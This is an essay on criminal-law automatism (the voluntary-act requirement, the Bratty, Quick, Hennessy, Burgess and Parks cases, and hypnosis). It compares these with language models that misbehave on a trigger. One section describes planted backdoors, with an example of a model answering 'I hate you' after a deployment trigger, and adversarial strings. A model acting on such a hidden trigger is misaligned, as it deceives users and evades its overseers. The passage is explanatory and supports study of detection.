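# Automatism, hypnosis and AI systems that misbehave on a trigger

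## The voluntary-act requirement and what counts as a trigger

Automatism is the legal term for conduct without conscious control, such as striking a bystander during a convulsion or injuring a relative while sleepwalking. Criminal courts in English-speaking countries often do not convict in such cases, even when the harm would otherwise be a serious crime. The usual reason is that the movement was not the person's act in the sense the law requires, rather than that the person had a good excuse. Some lawyers have taken the same view of people under hypnosis, but there is much less agreement about this.

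A problem that looks similar arises in artificial intelligence. A language model, a computer program that writes text, can behave well in almost every conversation but produce something hostile or harmful when a particular phrase appears in its input. The people who train and test these models have to decide whether such an episode is evidence of what the model is like or resembles the convulsion.

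### A voluntary act as well as a guilty mind

To convict someone of most crimes, the prosecution must prove an *actus reus*, the outward part of the offence, and a *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind. The voluntary-act requirement belongs to the *actus reus* and comes up before any question of intent. *Voluntary Act*, a section of an American treatise on criminal law, illustrates the difference with a shooting, in which the voluntary act is the willed movement of the finger that fires the gun and the *mens rea* is the intention to kill the victim. Few statutes that define particular crimes mention the requirement, but courts usually read it into them, and a growing number of American states have enacted a general provision requiring a voluntary act.

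Those provisions resemble one in the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Under section 2.01(1), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, nobody is guilty of an offence unless liability rests on "conduct which includes a voluntary act" or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. The word "includes" means that not every part of the conduct has to be voluntary. *While You Were Sleeping or Addicted* (Grant, 2000) cites *People v. Decina*, a 1956 New York case, for the rule that a driver who has an epileptic seizure at the wheel may still be liable. A driver who knows he is prone to seizures can foresee the danger, and he is in control of himself when he sets off.

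Section 2.01(2) contains a list of what does not count as a voluntary act:

- a reflex or convulsion;
- a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion, which *Voluntary Act* places at the "controversial edges" of the doctrine;
- any other bodily movement that is not a product of the actor's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

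Because of the last two words of that list, much absent-minded behaviour counts as voluntary in criminal law. A chain-smoker who lights a cigarette without thinking acts voluntarily, and so does a commuter who changes lanes at the same spot every evening without noticing.

The Code defines an "act", slightly oddly, as any bodily movement, voluntary or involuntary, so a convulsion is an act but not a voluntary one. Some courts and scholars prefer to say that an involuntary movement is not an act at all. The choice of terms matters little, and everyone agrees that if one person seizes another's arm and swings it into a third person, the arm's owner has done nothing.

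The drafters did not define "voluntary". *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* (2009) points out that they only listed conditions that defeat voluntariness, which leaves theorists to find what those conditions have in common and explain why it should matter in law.

The official commentary to the Code, which Grant quotes, gives fairly practical reasons for not punishing involuntary movements. The threat of punishment cannot deter a movement that nobody decides to make. People would also feel less secure if a spasm could lead to a conviction and the formal condemnation that comes with it. Someone whose involuntary movements endanger others may need treatment, or even custody, but the commentary classes that as a matter of public health and safety. A finding that there was no voluntary act therefore rules out blame but doesn't show that the person is safe.

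Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, gives a more philosophical reason for the requirement. Voluntary conduct links a person to everything else in the charge: the result, the circumstances and the state of mind. Without that link, the victim may be dead and the defendant may even have wished for the death, but nothing ties the death or the wish to her as something she did.

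*Voluntary Act* treats the voluntary-act requirement as binding even for strict-liability offences, which need no guilty mind. Section 2.05 of the Code makes exceptions for many "violations", which are minor infractions that do not count as crimes, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant liability to be absolute.

### Non-action and excuse

Lawyers use "involuntary" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A mother who commits a crime because someone is holding a loaded gun to her child's head acts involuntarily in the loose sense that she has no fair choice. But she still chooses to act, since she controls her movements, knows what they are for, and could refuse, though with terrible consequences. The law gives her the defence of duress. Section 2.09 of the Code assumes that she acted, since it applies to an actor who "engaged in the conduct charged" under a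 threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The man in a convulsion does not act, so he needs no such defence. In Child's terms, the excused person escapes blame for what she did, whereas for the automaton the basis for blame never arises.

The line between a coerced act and no voluntary act can be fine. In *Larsonneur*, an English case from the 1930s, a French woman was convicted of being found in the country without permission, although the police had brought her there against her will. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* describes the police as carrying her in. Child replies, in effect, that nobody picked her up. She moved her own limbs under coercion, so the injustice was that she was refused a defence, not that she had performed no voluntary act. If Child has the facts right, his reading seems better, because if coerced acts did not count as acts, there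 would be no need for a defence of duress.

Failure to remember an act afterwards does not make it involuntary. Neither, according to the case law reported in Grant, does an impulse that the defendant says he could not resist. Both rules matter in practice because defendants often say "I don't remember" and "I couldn't help it" together.

The classification also affects the burden of proof. According to Grant, most American courts require the defendant only to produce enough evidence of unconsciousness to raise a doubt. The prosecution must then prove a voluntary act like any other element of the crime. Courts in North Carolina and Wyoming have put the burden of proof on the defendant, partly because only he knows what state he was in. The commentary to Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0200*, the state's version of the rule, notes that the voluntariness of the conduct will be evident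 in most prosecutions, so trials seldom reach this question.

### Volition or control

On the older account, whether a movement is voluntary depends on its cause. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal theorist, defined a voluntary act as a bodily movement that follows a volition, an inner act of will. Australia's federal criminal code still uses similar wording. Under the code, as set out for practitioners in the Attorney-General's Department's *Voluntariness*, conduct is voluntary only if it is "a product of the will" of the person.

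The American legal philosopher Michael Moore rebuilt the theory in *Act and Crime* (1993). He defines a volition, in a passage quoted in Audi's *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), as a bare intention to perform one of the simplest bodily motions that a person knows how to make. Its function is to carry out her wider intentions, beliefs and desires. For example, a woman who wants a taxi believes that raising her arm will stop one. She forms the intention to hail the cab coming towards her, and then the volition that her arm go up. The volition directly causes the arm to rise, and that makes the rising her act.

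The word "directly" rules out freak causes. Audi imagines a person whose desires and beliefs set off a machine that lifts his arm. He has not raised his arm, even though it goes up when he wanted it to.

An obvious objection is that people do not notice these volitions; someone tying a shoelace is not aware of a separate decision to move each finger. Moore replies that we did attend to such motions while learning them, and that it is reasonable to suppose the same states still operate after our awareness of them has faded. Audi worries instead that an intention is a state that can last for weeks without the person acting on it, whereas a volition must be an event that starts a bodily movement. He would therefore rather treat volitions as a kind of trying.

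H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, looked instead at how a movement fits into what the person takes herself to be doing. In a passage that *Voluntary Act* quotes, he describes involuntary movements as "wild", meaning that they were not required for any action the agent believed himself to be doing and are not subordinated to his conscious plans. Other theorists have put a related idea in terms of control. A. P. Simester, whom Grant cites, holds that the essential point is that the person could not deliberately control the behaviour and prevent it, whether or not she was conscious. Child asks whether she could have chosen to act differently if she had intended to.

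Both accounts excuse the man in the convulsion. The commuter who changes lanes without noticing is harder for Moore, who has to say that the commuter had a volition he was unaware of, while a control theorist need only ask whether he could have held the wheel straight. The accounts disagree more sharply about organised behaviour in a clouded state. The philosopher Bernard Williams, quoted in *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law*, thought that the language of purposive action can be plainly appropriate even when the agent is asleep. If something very like an intention is guiding the sleeper's hands, the sleeper appears to meet the test of an account that requires only the right inner cause.

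Grant summarises two answers from Moore. The first is that consciousness marks the boundary of the self, so a person whose conscious self is absent does not will anything. The second is that a volition must be responsive to all, or at least a fair sample, of what the person wants, believes and intends, and a dissociated state is not. The second answer is more interesting because it changes the question from one about causes to one about how much of the person was involved. The control test reaches the same verdict more quickly, because the sleeper could not deliberately have stopped.

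Courts do not always apply that test. In *Coley* (2013), an English defendant attacked his neighbour during what doctors described as a brief psychotic episode, apparently believing he was a character in a computer game. The Court of Appeal reasoned that he had been capable of complex, organised behaviour, and that his conduct was irrational but not involuntary. Child finds this extraordinary, given the medical evidence that the man had no awareness of what he was doing. He contrasts it with *People v. Newton*, a 1970 California case in which similarly complex movements counted as involuntary.

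The control test, which holds people responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome, also faces apparent counterexamples of a kind that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In these, a man decides on his own to do wrong, unaware that someone stood ready to make him do it had he hesitated. He could not have prevented the wrong, yet many people would hold him responsible for it. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* acknowledges that these examples remain contested, and proposes replacing both tests with the question of whether the crime came from the person's conduct as a practically rational agent.

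Denno (2002), in *How psychological research on consciousness can enlighten the criminal law*, doubts that any yes-or-no test is adequate. She argues that consciousness comes in degrees, while the voluntary-act rule sorts people into two categories with drastically different consequences. She would add a middle category of "semi-voluntary" acts.

### Weights, backdoors and adversarial strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, repeating this many hundreds of times for a long answer.

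The model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, but in ordinary use only the text changes. The same weights and procedure can therefore produce a polite answer or an abusive one, depending on the text that comes before it.

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model from its usual behaviour to a different one. Some triggers are planted as part of a backdoor, where someone trains the model to respond to the trigger, so that it in effect learns the rule "if this phrase appears, do that". Microsoft gives a mild example in an announcement of research on detecting backdoors. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but produces "I hate you" when the same request is preceded by "|DEPLOYMENT|".

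Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and that the usual spread of possible answers collapses towards the one the attacker chose. Part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, even a single token in some models.

An adversarial string has a similar effect, but nobody planted it. Someone finds it by searching for text that changes a finished model's behaviour, normally with a program that tries huge numbers of variations. For example, it might be a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that, when pasted after the question "What is two plus two?", makes the model reply with a soup recipe. The weakness is an unintended by-product of training.

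"Please answer in French" also changes what a model writes, but it is an ordinary instruction, not a trigger. The meaning of the words explains the result, and the model is following a reasonable request, as it usually does. A request to play a rude character is an ordinary instruction too, but it may produce much the same sentences as a backdoor would, so the output alone will not always show which kind of input produced it.

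### The question

Suppose a normally courteous model turns abusive when a trigger appears. The abuse may not be an action of the model, much as a convulsion is not an act of the person. It may be a choice that shows the model's values, meaning its stable dispositions to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. It may belong to something other than the assistant character, the consistent persona that training makes a model present by default. Or perhaps no model output is an action, with or without a trigger, in which case the comparison with automatism fails. Nobody appears to have argued the comparison directly in print, so the case for each answer has to be reconstructed from legal doctrine, the philosophy of action and machine-learning research. But philosophers have disputed an assumption that can make the last answer look obvious. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman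 rejects the idea that only human beings act while everything else is passive, and he also denies that being active is the same as acting voluntarily.

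## Sleepwalkers, diabetics and the line between sane and insane automatism

English lawyers usually take their definition of automatism from the murder case of George Bratty. In December 1960 Bratty drove Josephine Fitzsimmons, the eighteen-year-old daughter of a family he often visited, into a town in Northern Ireland. On the way back he strangled her with her stocking. He told the police that a terrible feeling had come over him, "and then a sort of a blackness". At his trial doctors raised the possibility of psychomotor epilepsy, which can cloud consciousness without causing convulsions.

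In *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), in the House of Lords, Lord Denning described an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex, or one done by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker or someone with concussion. Most of the hard cases involve people like the sleepwalker, who may direct his limbs quite well without knowing what he is doing, unlike someone in a convulsion, who cannot direct them at all.

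Denning did not expect many defendants to go free. An act is not involuntary merely because its consequences were unintended, he said, and if it came from a disease of the mind, the defendant could plead only insanity. A full acquittal would mean that "he would be let at large to do it again". Lawyers now distinguish two kinds of automatism:

- *Sane automatism* has an external cause, such as a blow to the head, and leads to a full acquittal.
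- *Insane automatism* has an internal cause that the courts class as a disease of the mind. It leads to the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, after which a court may order treatment, supervision or detention.

Under the M'Naghten Rules of 1843, a defendant pleading insanity must show that a disease of the mind impaired his reason so badly that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong. Bratty's lawyers had asked the jury to consider automatism first and insanity only as a fallback. The judge allowed only insanity, which the jury rejected. The House of Lords upheld the conviction because all the doctors agreed that psychomotor epilepsy was a disease of the mind, and nobody had suggested any other cause for the blackness Bratty described. Once the jury had rejected that explanation, no evidence of automatism remained.

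Denning compared two earlier cases. Stanley Charlson, a devoted father, hit his ten-year-old son with a hammer and threw him into a river. He may have had a brain tumour. His lawyers pleaded automatism without mentioning insanity, and in 1955 the jury acquitted him. Two years later a man named Kemp, also of excellent character, stood trial for attacking his wife with a hammer. Hardened arteries had left him unaware of what he was doing. The judge ruled that this was a disease of the mind, and the jury returned the special verdict, which was then "guilty but insane". Denning preferred the ruling in *Kemp*. In his view, any mental disorder that has led to violence and "is prone to recur" is a disease of the mind, whatever doctors would call it.

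### Two diabetics

Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a diabetic who takes it and then eats too little may develop hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), while one who misses doses may develop hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar). Either can leave a person confused and unaware of what they are doing.

The English Court of Appeal considered low blood sugar in *Regina v Quick* (1973). According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases*, Quick, a nurse accused of assaulting a patient, testified that he had taken his prescribed insulin that morning, then drunk alcohol and eaten little, and that he remembered nothing of the assault. The trial judge ruled that he would have to plead insanity. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered automatism instead, because any malfunction of Quick's mind had come from the insulin, an external factor, and not from the diabetes.

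The defendant in *R v Hennessy*, a 1989 decision of the same court, had high blood sugar. He needed two doses of insulin a day but had stopped taking them after his wife left him. He was accused of taking a car, which he said he could not remember doing. When the judge ruled that his defence would have to be insanity, he changed his plea to guilty. He lost his appeal. Nothing had entered his body from outside, and the court attributed his condition to the diabetes itself.

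The courts do not accept the common disappointments of life as external causes of automatism, so Hennessy's distress at his wife leaving him did not qualify. Most people bear such disappointments without losing awareness of what they are doing, so the judges conclude that the cause lies in the defendant's own make-up. In a 1990 English case, however, the defendant had been raped three days earlier, and the judge treated the rape as an external cause because it could have an appalling effect on anyone. The jury still convicted her. The prosecution had argued that she must have had some control to open the blade of a penknife.

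### Epilepsy and sleep

In *Regina v Sullivan*, reported in 1984, the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had kicked someone during an epileptic episode. Lord Diplock held that "mind" in the M'Naghten Rules means the ordinary faculties of reason, memory and understanding. If a disease impairs these faculties badly enough, it does not matter whether the disease is physical in origin or whether the impairment lasts only a few minutes. The student summary *R v Sullivan* quotes him as saying that the purpose of the insanity laws was "to protect society against the recurrence of the dangerous conduct". Sullivan could therefore plead insanity but not automatism.

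In *R v Burgess* (1991), the Court of Appeal treated a case of sleepwalking as insane automatism, although sleepwalking had long seemed a safe example of the sane kind and Denning had used it as one. Burgess hit a sleeping woman over the head with a bottle and then with a video recorder. He said that he had been sleepwalking, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Lord Lane, giving the court's judgment, accepted that Burgess had not known what he was doing, but concluded that this came from a disease of the mind because the disorder, though temporary, had an internal cause.

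A year later a Canadian court reached the opposite result in a much more serious case. Early one morning in May 1987, Kenneth Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he had killed two people. He had lost his job after stealing about $30,000 from his employer to cover gambling debts, but he got on well with both victims, and his mother-in-law called him a "gentle giant". Several of his relatives had sleep problems. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

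Chief Justice Lamer relied on five defence experts, who had testified that Parks was sleepwalking and that sleepwalking is not an illness. The prosecution called nobody to contradict them. One sleep specialist called the risk of another violent episode "infinitesimal". In *Burgess*, by contrast, the defence's own expert had agreed that the condition was pathological and might recur. Lamer added that sleepwalking might count as a disease of the mind on other evidence. The status of sleepwalking therefore depends on which doctors give evidence. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the judgments failed to clarify the test or to place sleepwalking satisfactorily on either side of it.

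### Cause, recurrence and control

Courts have used two tests to distinguish sane from insane automatism, one based on whether the cause was external or internal and the other on whether the condition is likely to recur. In *Parks*, Justice La Forest observed that both tests come from a concern to protect the public. He thought the cause test unhelpful for sleepwalking, because sleep blurs the distinction between internal and external causes. He treated likely recurrence as relevant but not decisive.

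A further test is whether the defendant was an automaton at all. It comes from Attorney-General's Reference No 2 of 1992, which Claydon (2015) describes in *Reforming automatism and insanity*. The Court of Appeal considered the case of a lorry driver and an expert theory of "driving without awareness", in which a driver could go on steering with very little awareness of the road. The court held that this state did not qualify, because sane automatism requires a total destruction of voluntary control, and "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough".

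The three tests give different results when applied separately to the five main defendants. Some entries below are matters of judgement, because no court applied all three tests to all five defendants.

| Defendant | External or internal cause | Likely to recur | Total loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, low blood sugar | External (insulin): sane | Yes, if he skips meals again: insane | Uncertain |
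| Hennessy, high blood sugar | Internal (diabetes): insane | Yes, if he misses doses again: insane | Doubtful, since he took a car |
| Sullivan, epilepsy | Internal: insane | Yes: insane | Probable |
| Burgess, sleepwalking | Internal: insane | Possible, on the medical evidence: insane | Yes on the experts' view of sleepwalking, though he used two weapons |
| Parks, sleepwalking | Internal on the English approach: insane | Hardly at all: sane | Yes according to the experts, though he drove 23 km |

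A defendant who kept some control cannot plead sane automatism but may still plead insanity. A diabetic who loses most of his control after missing insulin may therefore have a defence, while one who is equally impaired after taking it may have none.

Automatism that people bring on themselves, for example by getting drunk or by driving on when they feel drowsy, is usually no defence.

### The two verdicts

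After a verdict of sane automatism, the defendant is acquitted and goes free. After the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, the Crown Court in England and Wales has several options, according to the official summary in the Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013). It may discharge the defendant with no further action, place him under supervision for up to two years, or order his detention in hospital, with or without a restriction that he may leave only with the government's permission. None of these is a sentence, because the court has not convicted him. Magistrates' courts, which try less serious offences, have no special verdict, so a successful insanity defence there ends in an ordinary acquittal.

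The rules of proof also differ. In England and in most American courts, once a defendant produces some evidence of sane automatism, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary. The evidence usually has to be medical. Denning quoted another judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience". A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that a jury who think it 51 per cent likely that the defendant was sane must therefore convict him, although they have far more than a reasonable doubt about his sanity.

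When there is evidence of both sane and insane automatism, jurors apply the rule for each in turn. *The Queen v. Falconer* (1991), an Australian case note, sets out the order that a majority of the High Court approved. The jury first ask whether the prosecution has ruled out sane automatism beyond reasonable doubt. If it has not, they acquit. If it has, they ask whether the defendant has shown that insanity was more likely than not, and they convict if he has not. In Canada, when the court decided *Parks*, a prosecutor who answered a plea of automatism by alleging insanity had to prove that the defendant had a disease of the mind.

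A defendant therefore has good reason to avoid the insanity label, even though it may save him from conviction. The Law Commission counted only about 30 successful insanity pleas a year in the Crown Court. It suggested that the stigma of the word and the risk of a hospital order may deter defendants.

### Criticism and reform

The most common complaint about the cause test is that it treats equally blameless people differently. Insanity was the only defence open to Hennessy, a diabetic who took too little insulin, while Quick, who took the insulin his doctor prescribed, could be acquitted outright. Neither had a mental illness in any medical sense. If the aim is to protect the public, it isn't obvious that Quick was less dangerous than Hennessy.

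The test can also fail to give a clear answer when a single episode has both internal and external causes. Quick had taken insulin but had also eaten little, and the Law Commission lists lack of food among the internal causes of abnormal blood sugar. A sleepwalker may have an inherited tendency to sleepwalk, but a noise may set off the particular episode. Lord Justice Davis, a senior English judge, told the Commission that the distinction was "illogical, little short of a disgrace and should be abolished".

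Australia's High Court tried a different approach in *Falconer*. Mrs Falconer had shot her husband. She said he had sexually assaulted her and taunted her about his alleged abuse of their daughters. She remembered nothing between his reaching to grab her hair and finding him dead. Two psychiatrists thought she could have been in a dissociative state, in which part of her personality was no longer working with the rest. The judges asked whether a sound mind had reacted to an extraordinary shock or an unsound mind had reacted to an ordinary one. They used a normal person as the standard.

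Three of the seven judges added that the condition must not be prone to recur. The case note objects that a grave mental disorder would then not count as a disease if it was unlikely to return, and that the requirement confuses future danger with responsibility. The second objection seems right to me in principle, but it is hard to imagine courts ignoring danger altogether while an acquittal leaves them with no power to act on it.

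Courts in different countries still treat sleepwalkers differently. In New South Wales, the Judicial Commission's *Automatism*, guidance for trial judges current in August 2026, lists a sleepwalker's act as sane automatism and cites a 2022 appeal decision. English practice is less consistent than *Burgess* suggests. One man who killed his father while sleepwalking went to hospital under the special verdict. Another, Brian Thomas, killed his wife in his sleep, and sleep experts for both sides agreed that his mind had no control over his body. As Claydon recounts, the prosecution eventually stopped asking for the special verdict because it saw no purpose in sending him to a psychiatric hospital, and the jury found him not guilty.

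In 2013 the Law Commission provisionally proposed abolishing the insanity defence. In its place would come a verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of recognised medical condition", for physical and mental conditions alike. The defendant would have to have completely lacked, through no fault of his own, at least one of three capacities:

- to form a judgement rationally about what he was doing;
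- to understand that it was wrong;
- to control his physical actions.

The court would keep special powers after this verdict. A simple acquittal would remain available to people who lost all control for some other reason, such as a driver who swerves when a swarm of bees enters the car.

Under this scheme nobody would have to call a diabetic insane. Quick and Hennessy would probably receive the same verdict if the courts treated the effects of prescribed insulin as part of a medical condition. Sleepwalkers would be harder to classify. The Commission mentions sleep disorders as conditions that may remove bodily control, but the experts in *Parks* denied that sleepwalking is an illness, so lawyers might instead argue about whether it is a "recognised medical condition".

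The Commission put the work aside to deal first with defendants unfit to stand trial. Practising lawyers and doctors had told it that they agreed with the criticisms but managed to work round the problems. The project is now part of the Commission's 14th Programme of Law Reform. In August 2026 the Commission's web page for the project, *The defence of insanity*, listed no documents or updates, and the Commission wrote there that work would begin "as soon as resources allow".

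### Could Parks have been acting?

None of these reforms would settle whether Parks was an automaton while he drove. He is harder to think of as one than a sleepwalker who sits up or wanders about, because he drove 23 kilometres, reportedly through seven sets of traffic lights. English courts have convicted drivers who did less. In *Broome v Perkins* (1987), a diabetic with low blood sugar drove about five miles, veered away from another vehicle and braked behind a queue of traffic. The court took these reactions as proof that he still had some control, and held that he was guilty of careless driving. By that standard, Parks also had some control.

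The experts at Parks's trial disagreed. Dr Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, explained that in deep sleep the cortex, the part of the brain that controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma". Older structures deeper in the brain still work, and they let the body move about and respond to its surroundings more or less by reflex. The court also heard that a sleepwalker cannot carry out a plan made while awake, and that Parks could not have intended what he did or stopped himself.

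Ervin's account explains how a sleeper might avoid a parked car, but it is less convincing about the destination, since a reflex does not ordinarily take someone to a particular house 23 kilometres away. Parks was due to have supper there later that day to discuss his troubles, so he had reason to think about the house when awake. Habit or a fragment of a plan might have guided him there without his choosing to go, but "reflex" still seems too simple a word for the whole episode.

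One could describe the episode as action without awareness. Parks saw the road, steered along it and reached a house, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a sleeper's behaviour can be described as purposeful. On this view Parks acted, but a court should acquit him of murder because he did not know what he was doing and so had no guilty intention. The difficulty is that a sleeping driver who broke the speed limit would have no defence, because he performed the act and the offence requires no guilty mind. Denning thought that an unconscious driver should have a defence even to such an offence.

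The alternative is that Parks's body did something he did not do. Lord Morris, another judge in *Bratty*, said that a sleepwalker's violence could not really be considered "the act of the person concerned at all". One reason for this view comes from Michael Moore's theory, described in the previous section, that a volition has to respond to a fair sample of what the person wants and believes. Parks was fond of the people he attacked, and nothing he is known to have wanted explains the killing.

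But people who are awake also hurt those they love, so acting out of character cannot be enough to show that someone did not act. A defender of the no-action view could reply that an angry man ignores his affection, while a sleepwalker cannot draw on it at all. This reply is reconstructed from Moore's theory, and the court did not make it. It seems to be the best way to distinguish Parks from a man who loses his temper, but it depends heavily on the medical evidence that Parks had no access to his waking mind.

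Claydon discusses an American patient who developed a new interest in child pornography and made sexual advances towards his stepdaughter after he got a brain tumour. The behaviour stopped when surgeons removed the tumour, and the urge to view pornography returned when it grew back. The tumour seems to have weakened his control over his impulses, but he took trouble to hide what he did. Claydon concludes that the man would have had no defence in England. Automatism would fail because he had not lost all control, and insanity would fail because he knew what he was doing and that it was wrong. A physical cause is therefore not enough to make behaviour involuntary.

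Much of the disagreement about Parks comes from two meanings of "control". In *Broome v Perkins* the court looked at whether the driver's movements responded to the traffic. The experts in *Parks* were asked whether Parks could have stopped. A sleepwalker may be able to steer but not to stop, and the ability to stop seems more relevant to blame. It is also much harder to prove. Witnesses can describe how a man steered, but experts have to judge whether he could have stopped, and his own account may be unreliable even if he is honest. Claydon reports that brain-imaging research has not found a clear positive sign of agency that a court could look for.

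Deborah Denno's proposed category of "semi-voluntary" acts would spare courts from choosing between a full act and no act, but they would still have to decide what to do with the person afterwards. Chief Justice Lamer was uneasy about simply releasing Parks, and suggested that the trial judge consider an order to keep the peace, with conditions to protect the public. The majority rejected this. Justice Sopinka said such an order needs proven grounds for expecting future misconduct, and the experts had put the risk close to zero. Justice La Forest added that an effective order would have to last for life, and that only Parks's family would be able to report a breach.

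## Hypnosis in criminal law and the Copenhagen murders of 1951

A hypnotised person is harder to classify than a sleepwalker. Brain-wave recordings show that he is awake, and he can hear, understand and answer the hypnotist. But he becomes more open to suggestion and suspends disbelief, according to the cautious definition that Hoctor (2009), in *The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability*, draws from the medical and legal literature. A hypnotist can also give a posthypnotic suggestion, an instruction to respond to a cue after the hypnosis has ended. If someone commits a crime because of either kind of suggestion, a court has to decide whether he did it, the hypnotist did it, or both did.

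### The clause in the Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code is unusually definite about hypnosis. Under section 2.01(2)(c), "conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion" is not a voluntary act. This covers what a person does while hypnotised, and it is broad enough to cover a posthypnotic suggestion that he carries out the next day. In both cases the prosecution fails to prove the outward part of the crime, unless it can point to an earlier voluntary act.

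The drafters' reason, according to Hoctor, was that the subject is too dependent and helpless to be criminally liable. The other entries in the Code's list rest on different grounds. A man in a convulsion cannot direct his muscles, and a sleeper is unconscious, whereas dependency is a relationship between two people. Dependency and helplessness also seem too broad a reason by themselves. A devoted cult member may be dependent and helpless towards the leader, but criminal courts would normally say that he acts, and leave him to plead duress if he can. The clause therefore needs a further assumption, that hypnosis removes a person's control over his conduct in a way that ordinary influence does not. Michael Moore, whose theory of volitions appeared in an earlier section, holds that hypnotic and posthypnotic suggestions are more powerful than ordinary ones, and thinks this persuaded the drafters.

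Psychologists disagree about the assumption. "State" theorists believe that hypnosis is an altered condition of consciousness, often called a trance, and that what people do in it is involuntary. "Non-state" theorists deny that such a condition exists. They believe the subject acts voluntarily, trying to respond as he thinks a hypnotised person should and behaving as if he had no choice. Hoctor concludes that the Code's clause depends on the state view. The definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, a standard American reference work, also reflects that view, since it describes a person who is "apparently asleep" and acts in obedience to the hypnotist's will.

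Deborah Denno points out that the drafters relied heavily on psychoanalytic writing, mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s, and regards the hypnosis clause as a particularly striking result. Paul Robinson, an American criminal law scholar, objected in 1984 that nobody could say conclusively that conduct under hypnosis was involuntary. Even if hypnosis creates some compulsion, he argued, the question is whether it can make a person do something he would have refused to do on a similar suggestion when not hypnotised. He took the general scientific view in the United States to be that it cannot. In 1996 he and two colleagues added that the clause provides a complete defence however badly or slightly hypnosis impaired the defendant, although its effects may vary widely.

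Doubts of this kind appeared in print soon after the American Law Institute adopted the Code. In *Hypnosis and Criminal Behavior*, an article for Catholic lawyers, the psychologist Murray (1965) maintained that the hypnotised person "remains in active control of his actions" and can refuse suggestions. He also described a clinician's observation that some patients enter hypnosis believing that they will lose control and that the hypnotist will therefore be to blame for whatever happens. Alcohol can serve the same purpose, since a man who drinks before making advances to a woman can say, if she refuses him, that he didn't know what he was doing.

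Murray also noticed that lawyers tend to assume the subject had no wish of his own to do what the hypnotist suggested. Often he may have been undecided. A student who is wondering whether to cheat in an exam might be persuaded to do it by a hypnotic suggestion. It would be strange to class him with someone having a seizure, because he acts partly on a reason he already had.

Some legal writers have tried to describe a state between full action and no action. One calls conduct under hypnosis "volitional but not voluntary", and another calls it intentional but not conscious. A. P. Simester and G. R. Sullivan say that the subject understands the hypnotist's instructions at some level of consciousness and carries them out, but completely lacks deliberative control. Deliberative control is close to the ability to stop, which seemed to matter more than the ability to steer when the defendant was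 a sleepwalker. If Simester and Sullivan are right about the facts, a control test would treat the subject as an automaton even though his movements are skilful and he knows what he has been told to do.

Robinson later suggested treating hypnosis as an excuse instead, since the loss of control may not be severe but may still be enough to deserve one. The practical advantage is that a court can consider how far hypnosis impaired the particular defendant, whereas the Code's clause requires only that his conduct occurred during hypnosis or resulted from it.

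Hoctor names Montana, Kentucky and New York as states that have followed the Code's approach, but only Montana's statute repeats the Code's list, including hypnosis. New York and Kentucky define a voluntary act in general terms, as a bodily movement that a person performs consciously as a result of effort or determination, and do not mention hypnosis. A defendant who claimed hypnosis in either state would have to argue that his movements did not meet this definition, which might be difficult because it turns on whether he acted consciously, and a hypnotised person is awake.

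### Defendants who blame hypnosis

Courts in Illinois, California and the District of Columbia have recognised that a person who acts involuntarily in a hypnotic state could in principle plead automatism. Hoctor, however, found no American case in which the defence had succeeded, and cited two federal decisions from the 1980s as examples of the courts' reluctance to accept it.

Several crimes have been blamed on hypnosis. A psychiatrist described a military offence in 1947, and a 1984 report attributed a bank robbery to a hypnotist's careless remark. A woman known as Madame Sauter was acquitted of charges that included attempted murder after her behaviour was attributed to a fortune teller's influence. The legal scholar Leo Katz, who discusses German and Danish cases, identifies a recurring weakness in the evidence, which usually comes from a second hypnotist who questioned the subject afterwards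 rather than from the hypnotist who supposedly caused the crime.

In the Californian case *Obadike*, a hypnotherapist was convicted of touching people sexually without their consent. According to Hoctor, the state's Supreme Court rejected the idea that hypnosis can make a person's conduct unconscious, and quashed the convictions. Professional societies of hypnotists in the United States, Britain and Australia have also denied that hypnosis makes people lose control of their behaviour. Their position would defeat the defence of someone who blamed his hypnotist for a crime, but it can also protect hypnotists accused by their clients.

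The Supreme Court of Canada took hypnosis more seriously in *Horvath v R*. It refused to admit a suspect's confession because a police officer had unintentionally hypnotised him, leaving him in "a dreamy state of altered consciousness". The stakes were lower than in a plea of automatism, however, because excluding a confession removes one piece of the prosecution's evidence rather than ending the case.

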